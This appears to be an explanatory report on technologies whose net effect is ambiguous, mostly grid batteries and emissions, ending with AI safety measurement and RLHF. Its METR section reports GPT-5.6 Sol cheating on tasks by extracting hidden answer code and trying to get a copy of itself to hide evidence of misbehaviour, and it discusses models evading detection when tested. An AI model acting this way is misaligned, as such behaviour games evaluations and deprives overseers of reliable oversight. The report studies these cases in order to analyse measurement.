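A grid battery stores electricity when it is plentiful and returns it when it is scarce. Governments support storage largely because it makes wind and solar power easier to use. But a battery can store electricity from any source, including coal, so it can raise emissions even though it burns no fuel itself. Better storage is grey in the wider sense because its effect on emissions depends on which power plants it helps. Grid batteries are already operating, so researchers can estimate this effect hour by hour.

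### How a battery earns money and causes emissions

The owner charges the battery when electricity is cheap and sells the power when it is expensive, which is called arbitrage. Texan prices in Jacobsen (2016), *Economics and Policy of Large-Scale Battery Storage*, ranged from about $28 per megawatt-hour (MWh) before dawn to about $79 in the late afternoon. A battery with a round-trip efficiency of 85 percent returns 0.85 MWh for each MWh it takes in. At those prices, its owner could buy 1 MWh for about $28 and sell the 0.85 MWh for about $67, before the cost of the battery.

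When the battery charges, some power plant has to produce more, and when it discharges, some plant can produce less. The plant that adjusts is the marginal plant, and only its emissions matter here, not the average for the grid. For each MWh charged,

change in emissions = a − 0.85 × b

where a is the emissions per MWh of the plant that supplies the charging power, and b is the emissions per MWh of the plant that cuts back later. The table assumes that coal power emits 0.95 tons of carbon dioxide per MWh and gas power 0.40.

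| Source of charging power | Plant that cuts back later | Change in emissions per MWh charged (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Gas | +0.61 |
| Gas | Gas | +0.06 |
| Solar power that would otherwise go to waste | Gas | −0.34 |
| Gas | Coal | −0.41 |

The first case arises easily on a grid that uses both coal and gas. Coal plants are often cheap to run but slow to adjust, so they have spare capacity at night, while gas plants that can start quickly meet the afternoon peak. A battery charged at night then replaces expensive gas power with cheap coal power. Even if similar gas plants run at night and in the afternoon, emissions rise slightly because the battery loses 15 percent of the electricity.

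Solar power helps this much only if nobody else could have used it. If the solar farm could have sold the electricity to other customers, another plant has to supply them while the battery charges. On a grid where the battery always replaces gas, about 64 percent of its charging power would have to come from wind or solar that would otherwise be wasted to offset the emissions from charging with coal the rest of the time.

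### What the first American studies found

Carson and Novan (2013), in *The private and social economics of bulk electricity storage*, studied arbitrage in Texas, which already had a lot of wind power by American standards. They estimated that each MWh stored would add 0.19 tons of carbon dioxide. As Jacobsen explains, storage allowed wind farms to keep running on windy nights, but it also made it profitable to keep coal plants running, and the second effect was larger. In the worked example, emissions would rise by 0.19 tons if coal supplied about a quarter of the charging power, gas supplied the rest, and the battery then replaced gas. Sulphur dioxide emissions, which come mainly from coal, also rose.

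Other ways of smoothing demand can have the same effect. Jacobsen describes a study by Holland and Mansur of electricity prices that vary by time of day, which encourage people to shift their use to cheaper hours. They found that making demand 10 percent less variable within each day raised carbon dioxide emissions by 0.2 percent. Like storage, steadier demand helps any plant that cannot adjust its output quickly, whether it runs on coal or wind.

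Hittinger and Azevedo (2015) extended the question to electricity markets across the United States. They modelled when a profit-seeking owner would charge and discharge storage, then used records of plant output to estimate which plants would respond. Scientific American's *Study Indicates Bulk Energy Storage Would Increase Total U.S. Electricity System Emissions* explains that storage would typically charge with coal power and replace gas. Storage could have lowered emissions only if it had no losses, and then only in some places.

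These results describe the grids of about 2009 to 2011, when wind and solar farms rarely had to hold back output. Many early studies also assumed that wind could never be the marginal source. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) dropped that assumption in *Wind can reduce storage-induced emissions at grid scales* and compared two parts of the Midwestern grid. Storage would add 102 kilograms of carbon dioxide per MWh delivered in the northern part, where wind supplied about 27 percent of electricity, and 182 kilograms in the central part, where wind supplied about 4 percent.

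Wind therefore seems to reduce the harm, but storage still raised emissions in the windier region. Much of the remaining increase came from electricity lost in charging and discharging. In one illustration from the northern region, the marginal plants emitted 539 kilograms per MWh when the battery charged and 501 when it discharged, a difference of 38. But a battery with 88 percent efficiency draws about 1.14 MWh for every MWh it delivers, and generating the extra electricity adds about 74 kilograms.

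In *How does new energy storage affect the operation and revenue of existing generation?*, Goteti, Hittinger and colleagues used prices and plant records from 2016. They found that storage would increase coal power and reduce gas power in the West and Midwest, but do the opposite in New England and California, which already had a favourable mix of plants.

A simulation from the Rochester Institute of Technology, summarised in the institute's *Does energy storage make the U.S. electric grid cleaner?*, found that storage lowered emissions in New York, which used very little coal, but raised them in the Midwest. It would keep raising them there until wind supplied about 18 percent of the region's power, up from 10 percent at the time. This threshold is hard to reconcile with the increase that Li's team found at 27 percent. The two teams used different methods, and the result depends on whether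 the wind blows when batteries charge, so the 18 percent threshold may not apply to other grids. The increase in the Midwest was also small, with three gigawatts of storage adding about as much carbon as 6,700 cars.

### Cleaner grids and carbon prices

Craig, Jaramillo and Hodge (2018), in *Carbon dioxide emissions effects of grid-scale electricity storage in a decarbonizing power system*, studied how storage's effect on emissions would change as Texas cut its emissions. They assumed the power sector would aim for emissions 50 or 70 percent below the 2015 level by 2050. They used one model to choose which plants to build and a second to choose which to run each hour, with and without 500 megawatts of storage.

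Storage raised emissions on the 2015 grid. In the simulations for 2025, 2035 and 2045, it lowered emissions with either target, mostly because gas power replaced coal power and partly because less wind and solar power went to waste.

This reversal depended on a carbon price. To enforce the targets, the second model added a carbon dioxide charge to each plant's running costs. The charge reached $13 a ton under the weaker target and $43 under the stronger one. It made coal more expensive relative to gas, so the most profitable trades became cleaner. When Craig and colleagues relied on cleaner new plants alone, without a carbon price, storage raised emissions in 2025 and 2035 under both targets. In 2045 it still raised them under the weaker target but lowered them under the stronger one, where coal had almost disappeared and wind and solar supplied a third of the electricity. The favourable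 result for 2025 is therefore not a prediction for the real Texas, which has no carbon price.

In these simulations, closing coal plants early made storage less effective at cutting emissions. With fewer coal plants, the emissions limit was easier to meet, so the carbon price fell and the remaining coal plants became cheaper to run. Under the weaker target, storage then cut emissions much less or even increased them.

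### Effects on which plants get built

The estimates so far describe the dispatch effect, the change in how much each existing plant runs. Storage can also have an investment effect, because it changes which plants are worth building or keeping open. For example, a solar farm earns more if battery operators buy its power at midday, when it might otherwise sell at a very low price.

Bistline and Young, in *Emissions Impacts of Future Battery Storage Deployment on Regional Power Systems*, modelled both effects together and found that the investment effect was larger. They conclude that studies of dispatch alone probably understate how much batteries can reduce emissions. But storage could still raise emissions in some regions, depending on policy and market conditions. Reductions were more likely where wind and solar could compete with gas on cost.

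A small amount of additional wind or solar power could be enough to reverse the dispatch effect. EPRI's *Overview of Emissions Impacts from Grid-Connected Battery Energy Storage*, from a research institute for the electricity industry, reports a calculation for a 25-megawatt battery that can run at full power for four hours. Between 0.03 and 4 megawatts of wind power, or 0.24 to 17 megawatts of solar, would offset its added emissions, depending on the battery's location and use. If such a battery led a developer to build 4 megawatts of wind power that would not otherwise exist, it would lower emissions in all these cases.

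Storage can also keep older plants open. When Goteti and colleagues allowed unprofitable plants to close, gas turbines lost the most income because batteries replaced them at peak times. Coal and nuclear plants, which run best at a steady rate, gained most in the Midwest and New York, while solar farms gained most in California. *Does Electricity Storage Innovation Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* (2016), a working paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, uses a simple model to reach a similar conclusion, that the effect of cheaper storage depends on how strongly fossil and renewable suppliers respond.

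The investment effect is therefore the best argument that storage lowers emissions in the long run, but the evidence for it comes mostly from simulations. Researchers can look up which plants ran in a given hour, but they have a much harder time telling which wind farms were built because of a battery.

### Batteries that provide reserves

Batteries can raise emissions even when they do little arbitrage. Grid operators pay some plants to keep capacity in reserve so that they can respond quickly if demand jumps or another plant fails. A coal plant that provides reserves cannot sell all the electricity it could produce. If a battery provides the reserves instead, the coal plant can generate more.

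Researchers at the University of Michigan found this effect in market data from 2012 to 2014 for PJM, a grid that covers all or part of 13 eastern and Midwestern states and Washington, D.C. Batteries that provided reserves freed coal plants to produce more power, which replaced power from gas, the trade publication Utility Dive reported in 2024. Catherine Hausman, one of the researchers, still considers storage essential for clean energy but says that grids must also discourage coal.

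Simulations by Craig and colleagues suggest that providing reserves can affect emissions more than arbitrage does. On the simulated 2015 Texas grid, storage raised emissions more than ten times as much when it provided reserves as when it only traded energy. But in later simulated years, with a carbon price, providing reserves usually helped gas plants replace coal plants. The PJM data come from an earlier period, when coal plants supplied many of the reserves, so they are a weak guide to grids where gas plants or other batteries supply them.

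### California's incentive and the Texas market

California subsidises batteries in homes and businesses through its Self-Generation Incentive Program. The state wanted the program to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, but analyses from around 2018 and 2019 found that many of the batteries were increasing them. Customers run their batteries to lower their electricity bills, and the cheapest hours to charge are not always those with the lowest emissions.

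California then changed the rules to steer the batteries towards lower emissions. The program's greenhouse-gas signal tracks the grid's marginal emissions, so battery software can account for emissions as well as prices. WattTime's *Is battery energy storage (finally) living up to its promise* (2024) reports results from an evaluation for the state's utility regulator. The figures are in kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of battery capacity, and negative numbers mean lower emissions.

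| Batteries | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | +2.8 | −16 |
| Businesses and other non-residential sites | +7.8 | −3.5 |
| All | +6.9 | −9.8 |

It is unclear how much of this large improvement the new rules caused, because more surplus solar power and different electricity tariffs may also have contributed. The savings are also modest compared with what a battery could achieve. A home battery would save the same 16 kilograms per kilowatt-hour of capacity by charging fully about 47 times a year with solar power that would otherwise be wasted, if it replaced gas each time as in the worked example.

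In Texas, batteries respond to market prices without such a signal. A 2024 study by the company Tierra Climate, with WattTime and others, found that 92 percent of the batteries on the main Texan grid increased emissions in 2023. It also found that adding a carbon signal or a carbon price would make the batteries reduce emissions instead. WattTime has an interest in this conclusion, because it supplies data on marginal emissions. The 92 percent is a share of batteries, not of emissions, so it does not measure the total increase.

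The year 2023 was also unusual because a long heatwave pushed demand to a record and the grid operator introduced a new reserve service that batteries could provide. The fleet has since grown quickly. Texas had about 1 gigawatt of grid storage in 2021 and more than 12 by mid-2025, according to *When and How Markets Think for Themselves*, from the economics newsletter Knowledge Problem. A fleet that large can change prices and therefore which plants run, so the 2023 result may not apply to Texan batteries today. Repeating the calculation for 2025 and 2026 would show whether batteries that charge on midday solar power now outweigh those that still charge on coal or gas.

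Jacobsen suggests rewarding a battery more when it helps a wind farm than when it helps a fossil-fuel plant, but notes that it is hard to tell which one a particular battery is helping. A charge on pollution would avoid this problem because it would change the prices that every battery responds to.

### Efficiency and carbon levies on the Dutch grid

*The Unintended Carbon Impacts of Large-Scale Electricity Storage* works out when profitable storage can raise emissions, and tests the theory with Dutch data. In the model, each trade charges the storage with power from one plant and later replaces power from another. If η is the round-trip efficiency, the change in emissions for each MWh sold is

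emissions of the charging plant/η − emissions of the replaced plant

Lossless storage (η = 1) adds no emissions if the dirtier plants it might affect always cost more to run than the cleaner ones. The owner makes money only when a cheaper plant replaces a more expensive one, and under this condition the cheaper plant is never dirtier. Real storage loses energy, so it has to meet a stricter condition. At 90 percent efficiency, the plant that charges the battery in every profitable trade must be at least 10 percent cleaner than the plant it replaces.

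#### Why better storage can do more harm

More efficient storage wastes less power, but it can also be profitable at smaller price differences. Suppose coal power costs €50 per MWh and gas power €60. A battery with 90 percent efficiency needs about €56 of coal power to deliver 1 MWh, so it can profitably replace gas. Each MWh sold adds about 0.66 tons of carbon dioxide, based on the emission rates in the earlier table. Hydrogen storage, which returns only 37.5 percent of the electricity, would need about €133 of coal power to deliver 1 MWh, so its owner would wait for a larger price difference.

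In the Dutch simulations for 2019, dirtier plants mostly cost more to run within the usual range of demand. All five types of storage reduced emissions, and the more efficient types reduced them more. In 2022, gas was so expensive that coal power was consistently cheaper, and some types of storage raised emissions. Hydrogen reduced them the most because it charged mainly when there was surplus renewable power or cheap nuclear power.

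Low efficiency still does harm in any trade that uses coal. In 2022, the worst hydrogen trades added almost 2 tons of emissions per MWh sold, nearly three times the emission rate of the dirtiest Dutch plant. Hydrogen did well overall because few such trades were profitable.

#### What a carbon levy changes

A carbon levy raises the cost of coal power more than that of gas power. In the example above, a levy of about €7 per ton makes it unprofitable for the 90 percent efficient battery to replace gas with coal. Above about €33, it becomes profitable for the battery to replace coal with gas, which saves about half a ton of CO2 for each MWh sold.

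With many plants, the effect of a levy is less regular. A higher levy can make additional trades worthwhile that save only a little carbon, which harmlessly lowers the average saving per MWh. It can also change the order in which plants run, opening up new trades that add emissions. In the simulation for 2019, hydrogen storage had a worse average effect per MWh with a levy of €20 per ton than with none. A higher levy still cannot raise the electricity market's total emissions, because any increase due to storage is smaller than the cut elsewhere.

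A high enough levy stops every trade that adds emissions, but the levy needed can be far above the carbon price. For lossless storage it averaged at least €380 per ton in 2019 and €3,902 in 2022, while the average European carbon price was €26 and €81. The levy has to be this high partly because it must stop even trades between two plants with almost the same emissions, where it hardly changes the difference in cost. Much lower levies were enough on most days, and a lower levy is also enough if each trade is allowed to increase emissions slightly.

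The mix of renewable power matters too. With more solar power, the battery could still charge cheaply at midday and sell at good prices later. More wind power helped at first, but large amounts lowered prices at all hours. That left fewer profitable times to discharge, so the battery traded less and saved less carbon.

The Dutch model keeps the set of power plants fixed, so it leaves out the investment effect. It also counts only emissions from the Dutch market. The European Union's emissions cap covers Dutch power plants. If the cap is binding, a battery that makes a coal plant run more does not raise total emissions under the cap.

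### Whether storage encourages fossil-fuel inventions

Storage also affects what inventors work on. In the theory of directed technical change, the direction of research depends heavily on how easily clean power can replace fossil power. Without storage, wind and solar farms are poor replacements because fossil-fuel plants have to fill in when the weather changes. Lazkano, Nøstbakken and Pelli (2016), in *From Fossil Fuels to Renewables*, built a model in which better storage makes the two kinds of power easier to substitute. In the model, once they are substitutes, better storage encourages research on both clean and fossil power.

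Storage makes research on renewables more worthwhile because wind and solar farms can sell more of the power they produce. It also encourages improvements to fossil-fuel plants because they can then run at a steady rate, store surplus power and avoid the cost of repeatedly changing their output.

Lazkano and colleagues tested this with patents that firms filed in Europe, Japan and the United States between 1963 and 2011. They identified 19,232 patents for storage, 178,841 for renewable power and 154,041 for conventional power. In the version published in 2017, they estimate that one additional storage patent raises the probability of a renewable patent two years later by 1.09 percent, and that of a patent for more efficient fossil-fuel technology by 0.65 percent. A storage invention can therefore lead to further grey inventions as well as clean ones.

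This is better for the climate than an equal push for both, but the estimates measure patents rather than emissions. As with the car patents, storage patents could precede power-plant patents without causing them.

The data also end before most large batteries were built. When the working paper appeared in 2016, pumped hydropower, which stores energy by moving water uphill, still made up more than 90 percent of the world's storage capacity. Researchers could use newer patents to test whether storage still encourages research on fossil-fuel plants in places where batteries now charge mainly on surplus solar power.

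## Emissions as a yardstick, and what AI research has instead

Researchers can express the effects of driving rebound, extra oil from an old field and a battery charged with coal power in the same unit, tons of carbon dioxide. They can then see whether a saving in one place is larger than an increase in another. AI safety research has no unit that allows this comparison.

### Why carbon dioxide works as a measure

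Burning a ton of carbon produces about 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide, whatever machine burns it. Governments can therefore calculate most of a country's emissions from records of the coal, oil and gas it uses, and they publish the results in national inventories. Carbon dioxide also stays in the air long enough to spread around the planet, so a ton from Texas warms the climate as much as a ton from Poland. By contrast, much of the damage from sulphur dioxide depends on who lives downwind.

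Scientists can check reported global emissions against the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. One part per million of carbon dioxide in the air weighs about 7.8 billion tons, and oceans and plants absorb roughly half of what people emit. If the concentration rises by 2.5 parts per million in a year, about 20 billion tons have stayed in the air, so people emitted about 40 billion. Absorption varies from year to year, so this check can miss small errors, and it cannot identify a country that underreports.

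### How the measure becomes law

The European Union's taxonomy lists economic activities that investors can count as environmentally sustainable. For gas plants and cars, much of the test is a limit on emissions, measured in grams.

A plant that burns natural gas qualifies if its life-cycle emissions, including leaks from wells and pipelines, are below 100 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. The Climate Bonds Initiative, which promotes green investment, says this would require both leak control and carbon capture. Plants that receive their permits before the end of 2030 can use an easier test. Eurogas (2026), a gas industry association, says their direct emissions must either be below 270 grams per kilowatt-hour or average no more than 550 kilograms a year per kilowatt of capacity over 20 years. EUbusiness reports that these plants must also meet other conditions, including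 a full switch to renewable or low-carbon gases by the end of 2035.

A typical gas plant directly emits about 350 grams per kilowatt-hour, according to Clarity AI's *EU Taxonomy*, so it fails the 270-gram limit. Under the 550-kilogram limit, it can run for about 1,570 hours a year, or 18 percent of the time. If it switches after ten years to a fuel with no direct emissions, it can run twice as many hours a year until the switch. The 270-gram limit, like a fuel-economy standard, does not restrict use, so a plant that emitted just under 270 grams could run all year and emit more than four times as much per kilowatt as the 550-kilogram limit allows. Under the 550-kilogram limit, a more efficient plant can run for longer but cannot emit more in total.

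The choice of limits was controversial. People could agree on how much a gas plant emits and still disagree about whether to call it sustainable. EU Reporter explains that an earlier part of the rules already treated direct emissions above 270 grams as "significant harm" to the environment. The Platform on Sustainable Finance (2022), an expert group that advises the European Commission, objected that the easier test lets plants exceed that level, possibly for as long as they operate. It said only the 100-gram limit ensures a substantial contribution to climate goals. Austria sued to remove gas and nuclear power from the taxonomy, but Mondaq reports that the EU's General Court dismissed the case in September 2025 and confirmed that the Commission has broad discretion.

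Until the end of 2025, cars could qualify with official emissions below 50 grams per kilometre. Since then, only cars with no exhaust emissions have qualified, according to *Transport by Motorbikes, Passenger Cars and Light Commercial Vehicles*, an unofficial guide to the rules. The average European plug-in hybrid from 2023 had official emissions well below the old limit, but its real emissions were far above it.

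These limits predate a wider revision of the taxonomy. In November 2026, the Commission adopted simpler criteria, which will apply only after the European Parliament and Council have had at least four months to examine them (The Brussels Times, *EU taxonomy overhaul clears €1.2 trillion in green investments for scrutiny*). An earlier draft clarified how to calculate life-cycle emissions for a range of activities (Schmitz, 2026, *EU Taxonomy Overhaul*).

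### What a carbon account leaves open

Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for different lengths of time, so no single rate for converting them to carbon dioxide suits every purpose. Suppose new equipment cuts a gas plant's carbon dioxide emissions by 50 tons a year but leaks an extra ton of methane. Over 100 years, a ton of methane causes about 30 times as much warming as a ton of carbon dioxide, so the equipment saves the equivalent of 20 tons. Over 20 years, methane causes about 80 times as much warming, so the same equipment adds the equivalent of 30 tons.

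Analysts also have to choose between average and marginal emissions. Suppose a grid supplies 100 megawatt-hours, 70 from wind and nuclear power and 30 from gas plants that emit 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour. Total emissions are 12 tons, an average of 0.12 tons per megawatt-hour. If a new factory uses one more megawatt-hour and a gas plant supplies it, emissions rise by 0.4 tons. This marginal figure is the right one to use when deciding whether to build the factory. But applying the marginal rate to every customer would give a total of 40 tons, more than three times what the plants emit. Average figures add up to the grid's total emissions but can mislead people making decisions, as the battery studies showed.

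An emissions account also has to define which emissions it covers. The EU's car standards count only exhaust emissions, and the Commission had until the end of 2025 to adopt a method for full life-cycle emissions, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation (2025). In June 2026 the General Court annulled the EU taxonomy's criteria for aircraft manufacturing. The Commission had excluded business jets because they emit so much carbon dioxide per passenger-kilometre. One of the court's objections was that this figure measures emissions from flying an aircraft rather than manufacturing it, according to Mondaq's *European Court of Justice Rules on Taxonomy Criteria*. The extra demand from a grey invention also comes after manufacture, so an account that covers only manufacturing misses it. The European Commission's rules for low-carbon hydrogen address one such case by giving no credit for storing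 carbon dioxide if the storage increases oil or gas production.

The hardest part is the comparison with what would have happened otherwise. EU law sometimes fixes the answer in advance. For low-carbon fuels, the European Commission uses the formula

savings = (EF − E)/EF

where E is the fuel's total emissions and EF is the emissions of a standard fossil fuel. If EF is 94 grams per megajoule and E is 28, the saving is 70 percent. It is 70 percent even if the buyer would otherwise have used an electric motor, or nothing at all. A fixed comparison makes the rule easy to apply, but it doesn't reveal what the fuel changed.

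A carbon account can show how much a plant or a country emitted, but not necessarily whether an invention was clean, dirty or grey, because that depends on what would have happened without the invention.

### Whether safety scores measure more than ability

An equivalent measure for AI would need to add up across systems, represent the same harm wherever people use them, and allow outsiders to check it. The second requirement is especially difficult because, as *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out, the same ability can support chemistry lessons or cause harm, depending on the user and the setting. If safety were judged by ability alone, GPT-5 could rate as less safe than the much older GPT-2, which was too weak to help anyone design a weapon.

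In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried something more modest. They tested whether safety scores measured anything other than general ability, because they worried that a company could train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, or standard tests, of knowledge and reasoning. As a capability score, they used the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most, which captured about 71 percent of the variation. They then correlated the models' rankings on this score with their rankings on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means they are reversed.

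| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids stereotypes | −37.3% |
| TAP | Resists automated attempts to bypass its safeguards | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
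| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. For comparison, the average correlation among the capability benchmarks was 67.5 percent. The MT-Bench result is relevant to training on human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer.

How researchers measure a property can matter as much as which property they choose. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when its stated confidence is 70 percent. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while another, RMS calibration error, had a 20.1 percent correlation. The Brier score differs because it includes a term that depends on accuracy. For a perfectly calibrated model that is always 90 percent confident, this term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. For one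 that is always 60 percent confident, it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The more accurate model therefore gets a better (lower) Brier score, even though both are perfectly calibrated.

These correlations are much more useful for judging benchmarks than for judging research. If a new safety method raised every model's score by ten points, the ranking and the correlation would stay the same. Developers who spend the most on computing may also spend the most on safety training, which could produce a correlation even if ability did not improve safety. Ren and colleagues partly address this for TruthfulQA, where the correlation was still 69.7 percent among models without chat training. WMDP has a strongly negative correlation because it is a knowledge test with the score reversed, so it still measures ability very well. Reversing the score only prevents a company from presenting greater ability as greater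 safety.

A more direct test of a safety method would measure one model's ability and behaviour before and after applying the method. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks designed to separate ability from behaviour because, they note, researchers have often ignored testing norms like this one once a benchmark became popular.

#### Newer tests

The models in the 2024 study are now old, but later work supports its main warning. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and analysed 48 of them. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to one another. Rankings on benchmarks with the same safety label often agreed weakly or not at all. Sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than being labelled as tests of the same concept.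 The main findings held for models released before and after October 2024. Desai and colleagues stress that weak agreement does not prove the benchmarks are bad, because a word like "bias" can cover several different things.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for a single underlying safety ability in eight benchmarks. They used a method from educational testing, in which the chance that a model passes an item is

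P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Among the 134 models with complete data, one factor explained only 47 percent of the differences in ability across benchmarks. Three factors explained 77 percent, and the researchers named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a higher score on one benchmark often meant a lower score on another.

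AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, are no easier to rank. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three agent-safety benchmarks, and each benchmark ranked them differently. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how little of a harmful task an agent completes. This may be partly because it was too weak to finish the tasks, since the score does not distinguish failure from refusal. On R-Judge, which asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents, it recognised only 4 percent of the harmless records as harmless. R-Judge's main score is also flawed, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models with valid results.

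Wang and colleagues also found that the correlation between R-Judge scores and general knowledge depended on the scoring rule. The rank correlation was 0.71 for accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 for accuracy on safe records alone. Small samples were also unreliable. An apparent trade-off between two benchmarks across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, disappeared with 18 models.

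### Current candidates for a yardstick

Several measures already play some part in decisions about AI. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes a general capability index. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. Researchers also record how often models misbehave, databases collect incident reports, and developers rate the risks of their own models.

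| Measure | What it mainly measures | Does it add up across systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Ability | No |
| METR's time horizon | Ability on software tasks | No |
| Rates of unwanted behaviour | Behaviour under particular conditions | Only with data on use and severity |
| Incident counts | Reported harm and near misses | Yes, but the incidents are not equally serious |
| Developers' risk ratings | Mostly ability, combined with judgement | No |

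#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The index combines Epoch AI's data from 41 benchmarks using an equation much like the one above, with one ability value for each model. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores have meaning. Adding two models' scores is as meaningless as adding the temperatures of two rooms.

A single number seems to summarize models' ability better than their safety. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one general ability may dominate because language models all learn mainly by predicting internet text. Desai and colleagues likewise found that benchmarks for knowledge and for reasoning ranked models similarly. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind Epoch's index, accepts that one number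 cannot fully describe ability. Some models, for example, are strong at coding but weak at mathematics and vision. Developers can also train for popular benchmarks, which would inflate their models' scores.

#### METR's time horizon

METR gives a model software tasks and records how long skilled people need for each. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Hours are easier to understand than index points, but the horizon measures difficulty, and adding the horizons of two models makes no sense.

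In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The evaluation's result depended on how METR treated attempts to cheat.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
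| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. When Epoch launched its index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, changing the scoring rule can shift the result by the equivalent of about 23 points, more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

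#### Unwanted behaviour, incidents and risk ratings

Rates of unwanted behaviour come closer to what safety research tries to change. But they depend on the test, and METR thinks its prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A lower rate is also ambiguous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. In some incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

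Statistical checks can catch some hidden behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models through a prompt that they were being tested and should act with extreme caution. When the models changed their behaviour on only some questions, the checks detected at least 80 percent of cases from the pattern of answers, with a false alarm rate of 10 percent. If a model changed its behaviour on every question, an auditor would need earlier results for comparison. A model that hid its behaviour without such a crude instruction might be harder to catch.

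Incident counts are the closest of these measures to actual harm, and anyone can add them up. But a deleted file and an attack on a hospital each count as one incident. The total also depends on how much monitoring there is. METR credits OpenAI's extensive internal monitoring with finding incidents, so a company that monitored less could report fewer even if its models behaved worse. National carbon inventories have gaps too, but fuel records provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone observing the emissions.

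Developers' risk ratings sort models into levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "Critical" level for a model's ability to improve AI systems. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach it. These levels cannot be added up as emissions can, and companies define them differently. Outside checks are also limited. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

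### Whether partial measures are enough

Governments acted on energy long before anyone had complete carbon accounts. American fuel-economy standards from the 1970s didn't account for how far people drove or how factories made the cars, but they helped make cars lighter and more efficient. By this reasoning, AI developers and regulators can also make good decisions with measures that cover only part of the problem.

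The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol supports this. METR had no reliable time horizon for the model, but it used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model would not fully automate AI research. Narrow safety tests can be useful too. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found that AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of resistance to harmful requests. The uncertainty was large, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, but a developer who cares mainly about such requests has some reason to use either test.

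Partial measures are good enough for many decisions about one property of one model. They are much weaker evidence about whether a safety method is grey, because that also depends on how the method affects models' capabilities and use. In energy, anyone can convert litres of petrol into tons of carbon dioxide, and national fuel sales show whether savings per kilometre have reduced total emissions. No similar conversion exists between a refusal score and harm. Developers could make such a conversion easier to estimate by publishing how much people use each model, how often it misbehaves in ordinary use and how serious the consequences are.

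## Safety methods that made AI products releasable

Without a unit of harm, nobody can add up a safety method's effects on the world, but people can trace its effects on a product. The method may have given the system new abilities, made it more useful to customers by bringing out abilities it already had, or met a condition the company had set for releasing it. AI researchers call a gain in ability that is a by-product of safety research a capability externality, and some also use the term for gains in usefulness. Any of these effects can lead people to use AI more, but identifying each one requires different evidence.

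### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known safety method that also improved a product. A language model first learns to predict text, so it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers want to reward good answers but cannot write a formula for what makes an answer good, so they train a system to learn the reward, as *Compendium of problems with RLHF* explains.

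People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The scores should predict what people choose:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 points more than B, people should choose A about 88 percent of the time. The developers then train the language model further so that it produces answers with high scores. They also penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour, because the reward model is unreliable on text unlike anything people have rated. If β is the strength of the penalty, ideal training would make the new probability of each answer proportional to

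original probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose a model gives a helpful answer 10 percent of the time and an unhelpful one otherwise, and the helpful answer scores 2 points higher. With β at 0.5, training raises the share of helpful answers to 86 percent. Answers the original model would never give still have zero probability. In this idealised case, RLHF makes the model more useful without adding ability.

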